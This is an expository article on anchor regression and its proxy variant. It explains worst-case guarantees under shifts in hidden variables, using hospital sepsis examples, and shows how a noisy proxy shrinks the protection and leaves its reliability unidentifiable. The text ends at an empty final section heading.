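# Causal robustness when the variables behind a distribution shift are unobserved or measured by noisy proxies

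## Background: prediction when a background variable changes

A predictive model learns the relationship between inputs X and an outcome Y from past cases, and people then apply it to new cases. If the new cases come from a different distribution, which statisticians call a distribution shift, a model that passed every test on data from the old distribution can predict badly. A common source of such shifts is a background variable that influences both X and Y and whose distribution differs between the training data and the new cases. Anchor regression is a method for limiting the resulting error. It has an exact guarantee, but it requires recorded data on the background variable.

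Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the level of a marker in the blood. Patients with poor access to healthcare arrive late, which both raises the marker and makes sepsis more likely. Part of the correlation between the marker and sepsis in the hospital's records therefore comes from access to care. A second hospital then adopts the model in a city where nearly everyone has a family doctor. Access hardly varies there, so that part of the correlation is missing and the model gives too much weight to a high marker. Neither hospital recorded access to care, so the cause of the error does not appear in the data. Reweighting the first hospital's patients to match the distribution of marker levels at the second would not fix the model, because the relation between the marker and sepsis has also changed.

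Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, call this a confounder shift. Only the distribution of the hidden variable changes, while the mechanisms that produce the inputs and the outcome stay the same. They point out that a changed mechanism or a selection bias can produce the same statistical pattern but require a different remedy. A confounder shift can even reverse a trend. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulated environments that differ in the mean of a hidden variable. Y rises with X within each environment but falls with X in a regression on the pooled data.

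In medicine, socioeconomic status and diet often differ between hospitals or countries but rarely appear in the data, as *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) notes. In its experiment, the paper predicts three-year survival after heart failure across several medical studies. To recreate this problem, it deletes the patients' age, which is correlated with blood pressure, body mass index and survival.

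### A linear model of the shift

Any exact statement about protection needs a model of how the data arise. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, use a linear structural causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each variable is produced from its causes and from noise:

(X, Y, H) = B·(X, Y, H) + M·A + ε

H stands for any further hidden variables. The matrix B holds the effects of X, Y and H on one another, and ε is noise with mean zero. The matrix M holds the effects of A, the shift variable or "anchor", which is access to care in the hospital example. No other variable in the model causes A, and A is independent of the noise. All variables have mean zero, which analysts can ensure by subtracting each variable's average.

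The model has few other restrictions. A may directly affect the inputs, the outcome, the hidden variables, or all of them. The noise need not be Gaussian, and there may be feedback loops, provided the equations have a single solution. The analyst does not have to know B or M.

Deployment in a new place then amounts to an intervention, written do(A := ν). It replaces A with a new random variable ν and leaves B, M and the distribution of the noise ε unchanged. The new variable must be independent of ε. It may have a larger variance than A or a different mean, or it may be constant, as in a town where everyone has the same access to care.

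The predictor is bᵀX, a weighted sum of the inputs with coefficients b, and its residual is R = Y − bᵀX. Since every equation is linear, solving them turns the residual into

R = qᵀA + e

where e is a weighted sum of the noise terms. The vector q and the weights in e depend on b, B and M. After the intervention the residual is qᵀν + e, with the same q and the same distribution of e. A change in access to care can therefore reach the prediction error only through q, and q depends on the choice of b.

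To decide which changes the predictor should withstand, the usual approach is to fix a set of possible deployments and pick the b that minimizes the largest mean squared error over that set. Some methods use a ball around the training distribution, which contains every distribution within a certain distance of it. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a ball fixes the size of a shift without modelling how it arises. The ball may include changes that the data-generating mechanism could never produce if it is large, or leave out changes that matter if it is small. A causal model allows a better-fitting set, consisting of the distributions that result from some change in A. For anchor regression, this robustness set consists of all changes ν up to a certain strength.

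### Anchor regression and its guarantee

Anchor regression adds a penalty to ordinary least squares. In the notation of Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, with b for the coefficients, it minimizes

E[R²] + λ·E[(E[R|A])²]

over the training distribution. The inner expectation E[R|A] is the average residual among cases with a given value of A: how far off the predictions are, on average, for patients with a given level of access. The penalty is the mean square of that quantity, and λ sets its weight. Computing it takes a value of A for every training case. The finished predictor uses X alone, so nobody needs to measure A at deployment.

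Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that for every b this objective equals a worst-case error:

E[R²] + λ·E[(E[R|A])²] = the largest value of E[R²] under do(A := ν), over all ν with E[ννᵀ] ≤ (1+λ)·E[AAᵀ]

For a single shift variable with variance 1, the condition is E[ν²] ≤ 1+λ. With several shift variables, the matrix inequality means that, in every direction, the mean square of ν is at most 1+λ times that of A. A shift in the average raises the mean square, as does a wider spread. If λ = 3 and A has variance 1, the set includes a population in which access to care has twice the usual standard deviation, and a town where everyone's access is exactly two standard deviations below the old average.

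The proof is short. The noise part e has mean zero and is independent of A, so E[R|A] = qᵀA, and the training error splits into two pieces:

E[R²] = E[e²] + E[(qᵀA)²]

Under the intervention the same split holds with ν in place of A, because ν is independent of the noise as well and the cross term vanishes:

E[R²] under do(A := ν) = E[e²] + E[(qᵀν)²]

Within the robustness set, the second piece is at most (1+λ)·E[(qᵀA)²], and it equals this bound when ν = √(1+λ)·A. The worst-case error is therefore E[e²] + (1+λ)·E[(qᵀA)²]. This equals the objective, which is the training error plus λ·E[(qᵀA)²].

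The equation relates a quantity computed from training data alone to places where nobody has collected data. This is possible because the model is linear, so a shift twice as large as any in the data has exactly twice the effect on the residual. Yang and colleagues stress that this worst-case identity also requires ν to be independent of the noise. If access to care at the new hospital depended on the same unrecorded patient characteristics that make up ε, the cross term would return and the guarantee would fail. For the training data, *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) shows that A and the noise need only be uncorrelated, so some hospitals can have noisier data than others.

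Much of the literature writes the penalty differently. Rothenhäusler and colleagues split the residual R into the part that A predicts linearly and the rest, and weight the predicted part by γ and the rest by 1. The mean squares of the two parts add up to E[R²], so γ = 1+λ. Least squares corresponds to γ = 1, or λ = 0. The penalty λ can also be negative, down to −1. At λ = −1 the robustness set contains only ν = 0, so the method is optimized for a setting where A no longer varies.

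### One input, one shift variable

A small example from the appendix of Oberst and colleagues shows what the penalty does. Let

X = A + noise and Y = A + noise

where A and the two independent noise terms all have variance 1. X could be the blood marker and Y the severity of the disease, both driven by access to care. For a coefficient b the residual is (1−b)·A plus the noise of Y minus b times the noise of X. If the mean square of the shift variable at deployment is s, the mean squared error is

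(1−b)²·s + b² + 1

In training, s = 1. The error grows with s unless b = 1, so when the analyst knows only that E[ν²] ≤ s, the worst case lies at the upper limit. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best coefficient, b = s/(s+1). (For general variances the formula contains the variance of the noise in X. One equation in the appendix prints the variance of the noise in Y by mistake; that noise adds the same amount to the error whatever b is.)

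Least squares minimizes the error at s = 1, which gives b = 0.5 and a training error of 1.5. If s, the mean square of A, rises to 6, the error rises to 2.75. Anchor regression with λ = 5 minimizes the worst-case error for s up to 1+λ = 6, which gives b = 6/7, about 0.857. Its training error is 1.755, and its error at s = 6 is 1.857.

We can check the guarantee with these numbers. For b = 6/7, the penalty term E[(E[R|A])²] is (1/7)², about 0.0204. Adding five times the penalty to the training error gives 1.755 + 5·0.0204 ≈ 1.857. For least squares, the same calculation gives 1.5 + 5·0.25 = 2.75.

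| Predictor | b | Error at s = 1 (training) | s = 3 | s = 6 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (λ = 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.75 | 6.25 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 5 | 0.857 | 1.755 | 1.796 | 1.857 | 2.143 |
| Full invariance (λ → ∞) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Causal effect of X on Y | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 21 |

As λ grows, b approaches 1. At b = 1 the shift variable cancels out of the residual, so the error is 2 however A changes. On the training distribution, this invariant predictor's error is a third higher than that of least squares, and it remains higher until the mean square of A has tripled. Anchor regression with λ = 5 has lower error than the invariant predictor up to s = 13, far beyond the range it was designed for. Anyone who expects access to care to vary only somewhat more at the next hospital therefore does better with a finite penalty. As Oberst and colleagues remark,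 even least squares is slightly robust, because the guarantee at λ = 0 covers every ν whose mean square does not exceed that of A in training.

The last row of the table shows that the causal coefficient does worst once A shifts. This coefficient is 0 because X has no effect on Y in this model. A causal coefficient protects against interventions on the inputs, not against a change in access to care (A), which affects Y directly.

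### Invariance and its price

In general, an invariant predictor exists when some b makes the residual uncorrelated with A. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that the residual then has the same distribution under every shift that A can produce, and that the anchor regression coefficients approach such a b as λ grows. Such a b exists if A has no more components than X and the covariance matrix between them has full rank. If no such b exists, shifts in at least one direction affect the error whatever the coefficients, and the worst-case error grows without limit as the robustness set expands. Even then, the objective at any finite λ equals the worst-case error over the robustness set for that λ.

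When A influences Y only through X, and shares no causes with it, A is what economists call an instrumental variable, and if A moves the inputs enough to identify their effects, the limit for large λ is the causal effect of X on Y. Rothenhäusler and colleagues work through a case of this kind with a hidden confounder H:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise

A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, and its error is 5 under any shift of X. Least squares gives 5/3 because X is correlated with H, and its training error is 3.67. If A is replaced by a constant t, least squares has a lower error than the causal coefficient until t exceeds 2, twice the magnitude of A in the training data. With λ = 4 the coefficient is 9/7, and the causal coefficient has a lower error only when t exceeds about 3.5.

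So an input can be worth using even though its relation to the outcome is unstable. Evidence suggests that this is common in real data. In a benchmark by Nastl and Hardt, models that used every available input did better across 16 tabular datasets than models restricted to causal inputs, on both familiar and shifted data. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to hidden confounding, because an input that does not cause the outcome may still carry information about an unrecorded confounder.

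### Choosing the penalty

The theory ties λ to the size of the expected shift, which the analyst must guess. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that λ can also be interpreted in terms of quantiles. If X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian, the anchor regression objective equals a quantile of the mean squared error across values of A. Setting λ ≈ 2.84, for instance, minimizes the 95th percentile of that error. This interpretation helps an analyst who treats deployments as further draws from the same population of hospitals, but it is less useful when the next hospital is unlike all the earlier ones.

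Choosing a large λ by default is risky because it expands the robustness set in every direction at once. Londschien gives an example in which nine tenths of the training environments have shifts of size 1 along one axis, and the remaining tenth have shifts of size 3 along the other. To cover the rare shifts, anchor regression needs λ of at least 9. It then also protects against shifts along the first axis three times larger than any that occurred, which somewhat reduces accuracy on the common environments.

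In the largest application so far, the gains appear real but fairly small. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents, with the database's identity as A. For predicting creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead, linear anchor regression lowered the squared error by about 1% to 3% on three of the databases it had not trained on. This gain is more useful than the percentages suggest, because on some databases a model trained only on local patients needed about twice as many patients to match anchor regression as to match plain regression. The improvements were largest where the new database differed most from the training data, as expected from the theory.

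Choosing λ was hard. The researchers held out one training database at a time and picked the λ that gave the best predictions on it, usually between 0 and 3. They judged these values reasonable for ordinary adult units but too small for the most dissimilar databases, such as a children's hospital in China. The best λ also depended on how much conventional regularization (shrinking the coefficients toward zero) they applied. Noise levels differed considerably between hospitals, so the databases with the largest errors were not always the ones with the largest shifts.

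The same study fitted boosted decision trees with the anchor penalty and found comparable gains, but no theorem of this kind covers such models. Yang and colleagues likewise say of related methods that one can compute the training objective for a nonlinear predictor, but that the worst-case guarantee does not automatically hold.

The database a record came from is always known, but a person's access to healthcare usually isn't recorded. If the analyst uses a noisy proxy for access in the penalty, the same λ gives a weaker robustness guarantee.

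## What one noisy proxy still guarantees

Suppose the first hospital doesn't record access to care but does record how far each patient lives from the nearest clinic. Distance is a proxy, or imperfect stand-in, for access. Some people who live next door to a clinic can't get an appointment, and some who live far away have a car and a flexible job. Oberst and colleagues worked out exactly which shifts anchor regression still protects against when the analyst uses a proxy in place of the shift variable.

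### Assumptions about the proxy

The proxy W depends on the shift variable A and on noise:

W = βᵀA + noise

The coefficients β describe how strongly each component of A affects W. The analyst does not need to know β or the amount of noise. The unit of W does not matter either, because rescaling W does not change the penalty.

The proxy's noise has mean zero and finite variance, and it must be independent of A, so distance should be equally unreliable for people with good and poor access to care. The proxy's noise must also be independent of ε, the noise in the equations for X, Y and H. Among patients with the same access to care, distance must carry no further information about the blood marker or the risk of sepsis. This condition would fail if people with chronic illnesses tended to move closer to a clinic. The matrix E[WWᵀ] must also be invertible, so no component of W may be an exact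 linear combination of the others.

Epidemiologists make nearly the same assumptions in the classical measurement error model. *Regression dilution bias* describes the error as added to the true value and unrelated to it. The error is also "non-differential", which means that the recorded value doesn't help predict the outcome once the true value is known.

### The smaller robustness set

Proxy anchor regression minimizes

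E[R²] + λ·E[RWᵀ]·E[WWᵀ]⁻¹·E[WR]

The penalty is the mean square of the best linear prediction of the residual R from W. If A replaces W, this equals the ordinary anchor regression penalty, because the average residual given A is linear in A. The definition uses a linear prediction because the average residual given W may be nonlinear in W when the variables are not Gaussian. The analyst needs W only for the training cases.

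Theorem 1 of Oberst and colleagues states that for every b and every λ ≥ −1 this objective equals

the largest value of E[R²] under do(A := ν), over all ν with E[ννᵀ] ≤ E[AAᵀ] + λΩ

where Ω = E[AWᵀ]·E[WWᵀ]⁻¹·E[WAᵀ].

The guarantee applies to changes in A itself, even though the analyst does not observe A. Let Â be the best linear prediction of A from W, such as a patient's access to care estimated from distance. Then the matrix Ω equals E[ÂÂᵀ], which is the part of the variation in A that W can account for.

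The proof follows the one for anchor regression. The residual is again R = qᵀA + e, with e as its noise part. W consists of A and the proxy's noise, and both are independent of e, so

E[RWᵀ] = qᵀE[AWᵀ]

Substituting this into the penalty gives qᵀΩq. The training error is E[e²] + qᵀE[AAᵀ]q, so the whole objective is

E[e²] + qᵀSq, with S = E[AAᵀ] + λΩ

Under the intervention the error is E[e²] + qᵀE[ννᵀ]q. For every ν in the robustness set this is at most E[e²] + qᵀSq. The constant ν = Sq/√(qᵀSq) attains the bound, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that it belongs to the set. The worst case can therefore be a single town where everyone has the same access to care. (If qᵀSq = 0, every ν in the set gives the same error and there is nothing to prove.)

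We can now compare three robustness sets for the same λ > 0:

- least squares: E[ννᵀ] ≤ E[AAᵀ]
- proxy anchor regression: E[ννᵀ] ≤ E[AAᵀ] + λΩ
- anchor regression: E[ννᵀ] ≤ E[AAᵀ] + λE[AAᵀ]

The guess Â and its error A − Â are uncorrelated, so E[AAᵀ] is the sum of Ω and the mean square of the guessing error. Neither part can be negative in any direction, so Ω lies between zero and E[AAᵀ], and the set for the proxy lies between the other two. This is Proposition 1 of Oberst and colleagues, who also show that the proxy's set grows as the noise shrinks. The proxy's set is strictly smaller than the set for anchor regression if every component of W, and every combination of components, contains some noise. The two sets coincide if W has no noise and one can recover A from it exactly.

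So even a very poor proxy gives a guarantee at least as wide as that of least squares. But an analyst who treats W as if it were A will expect more protection than the predictor provides.

### Regression dilution

This loss of protection is closely related to a much older problem, regression dilution. If a predictor contains random measurement error, the slope of a regression on it is too small on average. Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, show that for a single predictor with classical error, the slope is multiplied by the reliability ρ, the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the recorded value. The slope shrinks because very high recorded values are partly due to very high noise. People with such values are, on average, less extreme than their records suggest, and so are their outcomes.

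In proxy anchor regression, noise in the proxy dilutes the regression of the residual on W. With a single shift variable A of variance 1 and the proxy W = A + noise, the slope of the residual on A is q, but its slope on W is only ρq. The penalty is the mean square of the predicted part of the residual, which is ρ²q² times the variance of W. That variance is 1/ρ, which cancels one factor of ρ, so the penalty shrinks by the same factor as the slope, from q² to ρq².

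Dilution is often harmless in prediction. Someone who predicts an outcome from a noisy blood pressure reading should use the diluted slope if future readings will be equally noisy. The undiluted slope matters for predicting what would happen if the underlying quantity changed. Anchor regression involves this second kind of prediction, since its penalty represents the effect of a change in A on the error.

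Morgan and colleagues note that with several noisy predictors, measurement error can also make individual coefficients larger. But it cannot make the anchor penalty as a whole larger, however many components W has, because Ω never exceeds E[AAᵀ].

Even careful measurements can have modest reliability. Morgan and colleagues estimated correction factors (1/ρ) from about 20,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, who attended a second visit about four years after the first. The factors were 1.08 for body mass index and 1.55 for a single reading of systolic blood pressure, which correspond to reliabilities of about 0.93 and 0.65. Averaging two blood pressure readings from the same visit raised the reliability only to 0.67. Some differences between visits were real changes in the participants, so the true reliabilities may be somewhat higher. Distance to a clinic, as a proxy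 for access to care, would probably be much less reliable than either measurement.

The error has a different structure when researchers assign each person the average value for their area, as they sometimes do. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study of radon exposure that did this. The true value is then the recorded value plus a personal deviation, called Berkson error, which does not dilute the regression slope. Proxy anchor regression still loses protection because area averages vary less than individual values. The slope of the residual on W is the correct q, but the penalty is q² times the smaller variance of W. The proof above still applies if the area has no other connection with health, since it needs only that W and e are uncorrelated. If 40% of the variance in access to care lies between areas, the guarantee is the same as for a classical proxy with ρ = 0.4.

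### One shift variable

For a single shift variable with variance 1, Ω is simply ρ, and the robustness set becomes

E[ν²] ≤ 1 + λρ

In the earlier example, X = A + noise and Y = A + noise, and every noise term has variance 1. Now the analyst observes only the proxy W = A + noise, which has a noise variance of 1.5 and therefore a reliability of 1/2.5 = 0.4. With λ = 5, the upper limit on the mean square of the shift variable is 3 instead of 6. The best coefficient b for a limit s is s/(s+1), so b is 0.75 instead of 0.857.

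The minimized objective is 1.75, which is the largest error for any shift up to a mean square of 3. An analyst who treats W as A would conclude that this limit holds up to 6, where the error is actually 0.25²·6 + 0.75² + 1 = 1.9375. The next table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities, always with λ = 5.

| Reliability ρ | Upper limit on E[ν²] | b | Minimized objective | Actual error at E[ν²] = 6 |
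|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A itself) | 6 | 0.857 | 1.857 | 1.857 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.833 | 1.833 | 1.861 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.938 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.32 |
| 0 (least squares) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

As the proxy gets worse, the actual error rises but the objective falls, so an analyst with worse data sees a lower objective value and could wrongly conclude that the error is smaller.

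Noise in the proxy reduces accuracy less than it reduces the guaranteed range. At a mean square of 6, anchor regression with A itself lowers the error of least squares by 0.893. With a proxy that is mostly noise (ρ = 0.4), the reduction is 0.8125, about nine tenths as much. In this example, most of the benefit comes from the early increases in λ, and only the later ones are lost to noise. At ρ = 0.1, about half of the benefit remains. The difference is larger for shifts far beyond the intended range. At a mean square of 20, the error is 2.81 with the ρ = 0.4 proxy and 2.14 with A itself.

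Oberst and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three shift variables, a noisy measurement of each, and λ = 5. They lowered the reliability in steps from 1 to 0.05, drew 5,000 datasets at each step and sample size, and tested every predictor under one strong shift. The error was close to that of anchor regression when the proxies were nearly clean, and it approached that of least squares as the noise increased.

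If ρ is known, the analyst can correct for it by dividing the intended λ by ρ, which here gives 5/0.4 = 12.5. The limit is again 1 + 12.5·0.4 = 6, the coefficient is 6/7, and the predictor is identical to that of anchor regression with λ = 5. But ρ is usually unknown, and a wrong guess gives the wrong limit. If the true reliability were 0.2, a λ of 12.5 would cover shifts only up to 3.5.

### Uneven noise in several dimensions

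With more than one shift variable, dividing by a known reliability is no longer enough. Suppose hospitals differ in access to care, A₁, and in diet, A₂. The two are independent and have variance 1. The analyst has a separate proxy for each, with reliability 0.5 for access and 0.1 for diet. Ω is then a diagonal matrix with the entries 0.5 and 0.1, and the limits are

- access to care: 1 + 0.5λ
- diet: 1 + 0.1λ

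With λ = 5, the limit is 3.5 for access and 1.5 for diet, whereas anchor regression with recorded A₁ and A₂ would have a limit of 6 for both. Raising the limit to 6 takes λ = 10 for access but λ = 50 for diet, and at λ = 50 the limit for access is 26, far above what the analyst wanted. Because the noise has changed the shape of the robustness set as well as its size, no single λ gives the intended set. Londschien described a similar difficulty for rare shifts, where the training environments themselves give the set an unsuitable shape.

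The example extends to two inputs, X₁ = A₁ + noise and X₂ = A₂ + noise, with Y = A₁ + A₂ + noise and all noise variances again equal to 1. The errors depend on the two coefficients separately, and each coefficient is s/(s+1), where s is its own limit.

| Method | Limits (access, diet) | b₁, b₂ | Training error | Error when both mean squares are 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
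| Proxies, λ = 5 | 3.5, 1.5 | 0.778, 0.6 | 2.174 | 3.221 |
| Proxies, λ = 50 | 26, 6 | 0.963, 0.857 | 2.684 | 2.793 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 5 | 6, 6 | 0.857, 0.857 | 2.51 | 2.714 |

Compared with anchor regression, over-protection against changes in access raises the training error by about 7% and the error at the intended limit by about 3%. In this example, that loss is much smaller than the loss from leaving λ at 5, so an analyst who is confident that a large shift is coming could reasonably accept it. But if the next hospital resembles the first, the predictor with λ = 50 is about a third worse than least squares.

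An analyst who knew the full covariance matrix of the noise could do better than adjusting λ, though this requires even more knowledge than a single ρ. Subtracting that matrix from E[WWᵀ] in the penalty removes the effect of the noise in every direction. If there are as many proxies as shift variables and β is invertible, the result is exactly the anchor regression penalty.

Uneven noise also changes which inputs the predictor relies on. Oberst and colleagues simulated data with three inputs that cause Y and three that are effects of Y, like a treatment that doctors start because a patient has sepsis. As above, the proxies had reliability 0.5 for the shift variables that affected the causes and 0.1 for a separate group that affected the effects. Proxy anchor regression put more weight on the effects of Y, and less on its causes, than a two-proxy method that matches anchor regression in large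 samples. The noisier proxies made the effects of Y appear less sensitive to shifts than they were, so the penalty reduced their weights too little.

### Exact invariance survives the noise

Noise does not affect every guarantee. A predictor is fully invariant to A if q = 0. To test for this with the proxy, one checks whether the residual is uncorrelated with W. From the model,

E[WR] = βᵀE[AAᵀ]q

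If q = 0, this is zero. The converse holds if the rank of β equals the number of components of A, since q = 0 is then the only solution of βᵀE[AAᵀ]q = 0. So when the rank condition holds, a predictor whose residual is uncorrelated with W is invariant to every change in A, whatever the reliability of W. The condition requires W to have at least as many components as A and to reflect every direction of A.

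In the example with one input, b = 1 makes the residual uncorrelated with both A and W. As λ grows, 1 + λρ grows without bound for any ρ above zero, so b approaches 1, though more slowly when the proxy is noisier. The coefficient in the instrumental-variable example from the previous section also approaches the causal coefficient, which is 1. For a limit s, it equals (s+4)/(s+2). Anchor regression needs λ = 17 to bring it within 0.1 of the causal effect, and a proxy with ρ = 0.4 needs λ = 42.5.

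Economists and epidemiologists know this result as the rule that a noisy version of a valid instrument is itself a valid instrument. Jiang and Ding (2019), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, prove it for the case where the instrument, treatment and outcome are all yes-or-no variables. In one of their examples, randomly chosen doctors received a letter encouraging flu vaccination. The standard estimate of the vaccine's effect is the difference the letter made to hospital visits divided by the difference it made to vaccinations. Random mistakes in the records of who received the letter would shrink both measured differences by the same factor, leaving the ratio unchanged. Jiang and Ding also show that random errors in recording the treatment exaggerate the estimated effect, while errors in recording the outcome reduce it.

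If no invariant predictor exists, however, the proxy noise matters even for very large λ. Let X = A₁ + A₂ + noise and Y = A₁ + noise, so that q has components 1 − b and −b, which cannot both be zero. If A is observed, setting λ very large amounts to minimizing (1−b)² + b², which gives b = 0.5. If A is measured by a proxy with reliability 0.5 for A₁ and 0.1 for A₂, it amounts to minimizing 0.5·(1−b)² + 0.1·b², which gives b = 0.833. When shifts have the same maximum size in all directions, the worst-case error of the second predictor grows about 44% faster with the mean square of the shift than that of the first.

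The equivalence also assumes unlimited data. In a finite sample, the estimated penalty is above zero even for a perfectly invariant predictor, because the residuals and the proxy are slightly correlated by chance. Londschien shows that when A is a set of equally large environments, this chance component limits the effective penalty to roughly the number of records per environment, however large the chosen penalty is. A noisy proxy makes the problem worse because it shrinks the real part of the penalty by ρ but not the chance part, and raising λ to compensate amplifies both.

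Noise in the proxy is more serious when it depends on the patient's health. Suppose the proxy in the one-input example is W = A + 0.5·(noise of Y) + further noise, as might happen if severely ill patients report their access to care differently. The residual is then uncorrelated with W at b = 1.5 instead of b = 1. The predictor with b = 1.5 has error 0.25·s + 3.25, where s is the mean square of A, and least squares has error 0.25·s + 1.25. The predictor that looks invariant is therefore no more stable than least squares, and its error is higher by 2 under every shift.

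## Why the data do not reveal how noisy the proxy is

If the first hospital knew the reliability ρ of distance as a proxy for access to care, it could divide λ by ρ and get the protection it intended. But it can't calculate ρ from its records of X, Y and W, however many patients they cover. Suppose distance is only weakly correlated with the blood marker and with the severity of the disease. This could be because access to care has little effect on either, or because access has a large effect but distance is a poor measure of access. Both explanations can fit the same records exactly, yet they imply very different errors in a city where access varies much more.

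Two causal models are observationally equivalent if they produce the same distribution of the recorded variables. A quantity that differs between two such models is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data can't determine it. In an appendix, Oberst and colleagues construct a family of observationally equivalent models in which ρ takes almost any value. The coefficient that minimizes the worst-case error differs from model to model, so it isn't identifiable either.

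### Different models, identical data

Their example has one input, one shift variable with variance 1, and one proxy. All variables are Gaussian with mean zero:

W = β·A + noise

X = c·A + noise

Y = α·X + d·A + noise

The three noise terms are independent of one another and of A. The analyst knows that the equations have this form but doesn't know the four coefficients or the three noise variances. Because the variables are Gaussian, three variances and three covariances contain everything the data can show. That makes six equations for seven unknowns. In the example the six numbers are

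E[X²] = E[Y²] = E[W²] = 9, E[XY] = 3, E[WX] = 1, E[WY] = 2

so the proxy has a correlation of 0.11 with the input and 0.22 with the outcome.

We can build a model that fits by first choosing a value of ρ. The variance of W is 9. A contributes β² = 9ρ of this, so β = 3√ρ, and noise contributes the remaining 9(1 − ρ). The covariance of W and X is βc = 1, so c = 1/(3√ρ). If the proxy is noisier, A must have a larger effect on X to produce the same covariance. Similarly, E[WY] = 2 fixes the total effect of A on Y at 2/(3√ρ), and E[XY] = 3 then determines how much of this effect is direct and how much goes through X. The variances of X and Y determine their noise variances, and the model is valid as long as no noise variance is negative.

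The next table lists four of these models and shows how well least squares performs in each after a shift. Least squares gives b = 1/3 in all of them, with a training error of 8.

| ρ | Noise variance in W | Effect of A on X (c) | Direct effect of A on Y (d) | Effect of X on Y (α) | Error of least squares if E[ν²] = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 11.1 |
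| 0.1 | 8.1 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 23.4 |
| 0.06 | 8.46 | 1.36 | 2.86 | −0.10 | 33.7 |

After the shift, the same predictor, trained on the same data, has an error of 9.5 in the first model and 33.7 in the last. Even the sign of the causal effect of X on Y depends on ρ. All four models have the same causal graph, so knowing which variables affect which is not enough to determine the error or the sign. In skewed or heavy-tailed data, higher moments may contain further information about ρ, but estimates based on them tend to be unstable.

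### What a wrong value costs

With one shift variable and one proxy, the uncertainty about ρ enters the worst-case error in a single place. Since E[RW] = qβ and β² = ρ·E[W²],

q² = (E[RW])² / (ρ·E[W²])

The worst-case error that anchor regression minimizes, E[R²] + λq², is therefore

E[R²] + (λ/ρ)·(E[RW])²/E[W²]

The analyst can estimate everything in this formula except ρ. In the example, E[R²] = 9 − 6b + 9b² and E[RW] = 2 − b, so the best coefficient is

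b = (27 + 2λ/ρ) / (81 + λ/ρ)

With λ = 5, the best b is 0.430 if ρ = 1, 0.516 if ρ = 0.5, 0.969 if ρ = 0.1 and 1.179 if ρ = 0.06. Proxy anchor regression with λ = 5 always picks 0.430, which is right only for a proxy without noise. (The general solution printed in the appendix omits factors of E[XW] in the numerator and the denominator. This is harmless here because E[XW] = 1.)

Suppose the analyst assumes a value of ρ and uses the b that is best for that value. The next table gives the resulting worst-case errors over shifts with E[ν²] ≤ 6.

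| Assumed ρ | b | Training error | True ρ = 1 | True ρ = 0.5 | True ρ = 0.1 | True ρ = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.430 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 21.8 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.516 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 10.7 | 20.5 | 28.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.969 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 0.06 | 1.179 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 20.7 |

An analyst who assumes a perfect proxy when ρ is 0.1 gets a worst-case error of 21.8, although 17.5 was achievable. The opposite mistake, assuming 0.1 when the proxy is perfect, gives 12.2 instead of 9.5. The first mistake increases the error by a larger amount, but the second increases it by a slightly larger percentage (29% against 24%).

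The two mistakes differ more in how they mislead the analyst about the largest possible error. An analyst who wrongly assumes ρ = 1 expects an error of at most 9.5, but the actual error may be more than twice that. If the analyst wrongly assumes ρ = 0.1, the expected maximum is 17.5, but the error never exceeds 12.2.

However, the cautious choice of b = 0.969 gives poor predictions if no shift occurs. Its training error is 11.6, while a model that ignored the blood marker and predicted the average severity for everyone would have an error of only 9. An analyst who considers both ρ = 1 and ρ = 0.1 plausible could compromise on b = 0.7. Its worst-case error is about 0.7 above the lowest achievable if ρ = 1 and about 1.1 above it if ρ = 0.1.

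### An experiment with an assumed reliability of 0.4

Oberst and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong ρ in the earlier simulation with three shift variables, again with λ = 5. They assumed ρ = 0.4 throughout, which limits the mean square of the shift to 3 in every direction. For each true ρ, from 0.05 to 1, they drew 1,000 datasets of 10,000 data points. For each fitted predictor, they compared the objective with the actual worst-case error for shifts within the assumed limit. They could calculate this error because they had chosen the model's coefficients.

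The estimated error was close to the actual error when the true ρ was 0.4, too low when the true ρ was lower, and too high when it was higher. The paper's appendix describes this correctly, but its main text wrongly describes the estimate as too conservative when the true ρ is below 0.4. A reader who relied on the main text would wrongly think it is safe to overestimate the quality of a proxy.

The formulas agree with the appendix. With one shift variable, the objective's estimate of the worst-case error is E[e²] + (1 + λρ)q², while the actual worst-case error up to the assumed limit is E[e²] + (1 + 0.4λ)q². The actual error exceeds the estimate by λ(0.4 − ρ)q², so the estimate is too low when ρ is below 0.4. In the example of the previous section, where X and Y are both A plus noise, a true ρ of 0.1 gives an estimate of 1.6 and an actual worst-case error of 1.84. With a true ρ of 0.8, the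 estimate is 1.83 and the actual value is 1.78.

### Using a lower bound on the reliability

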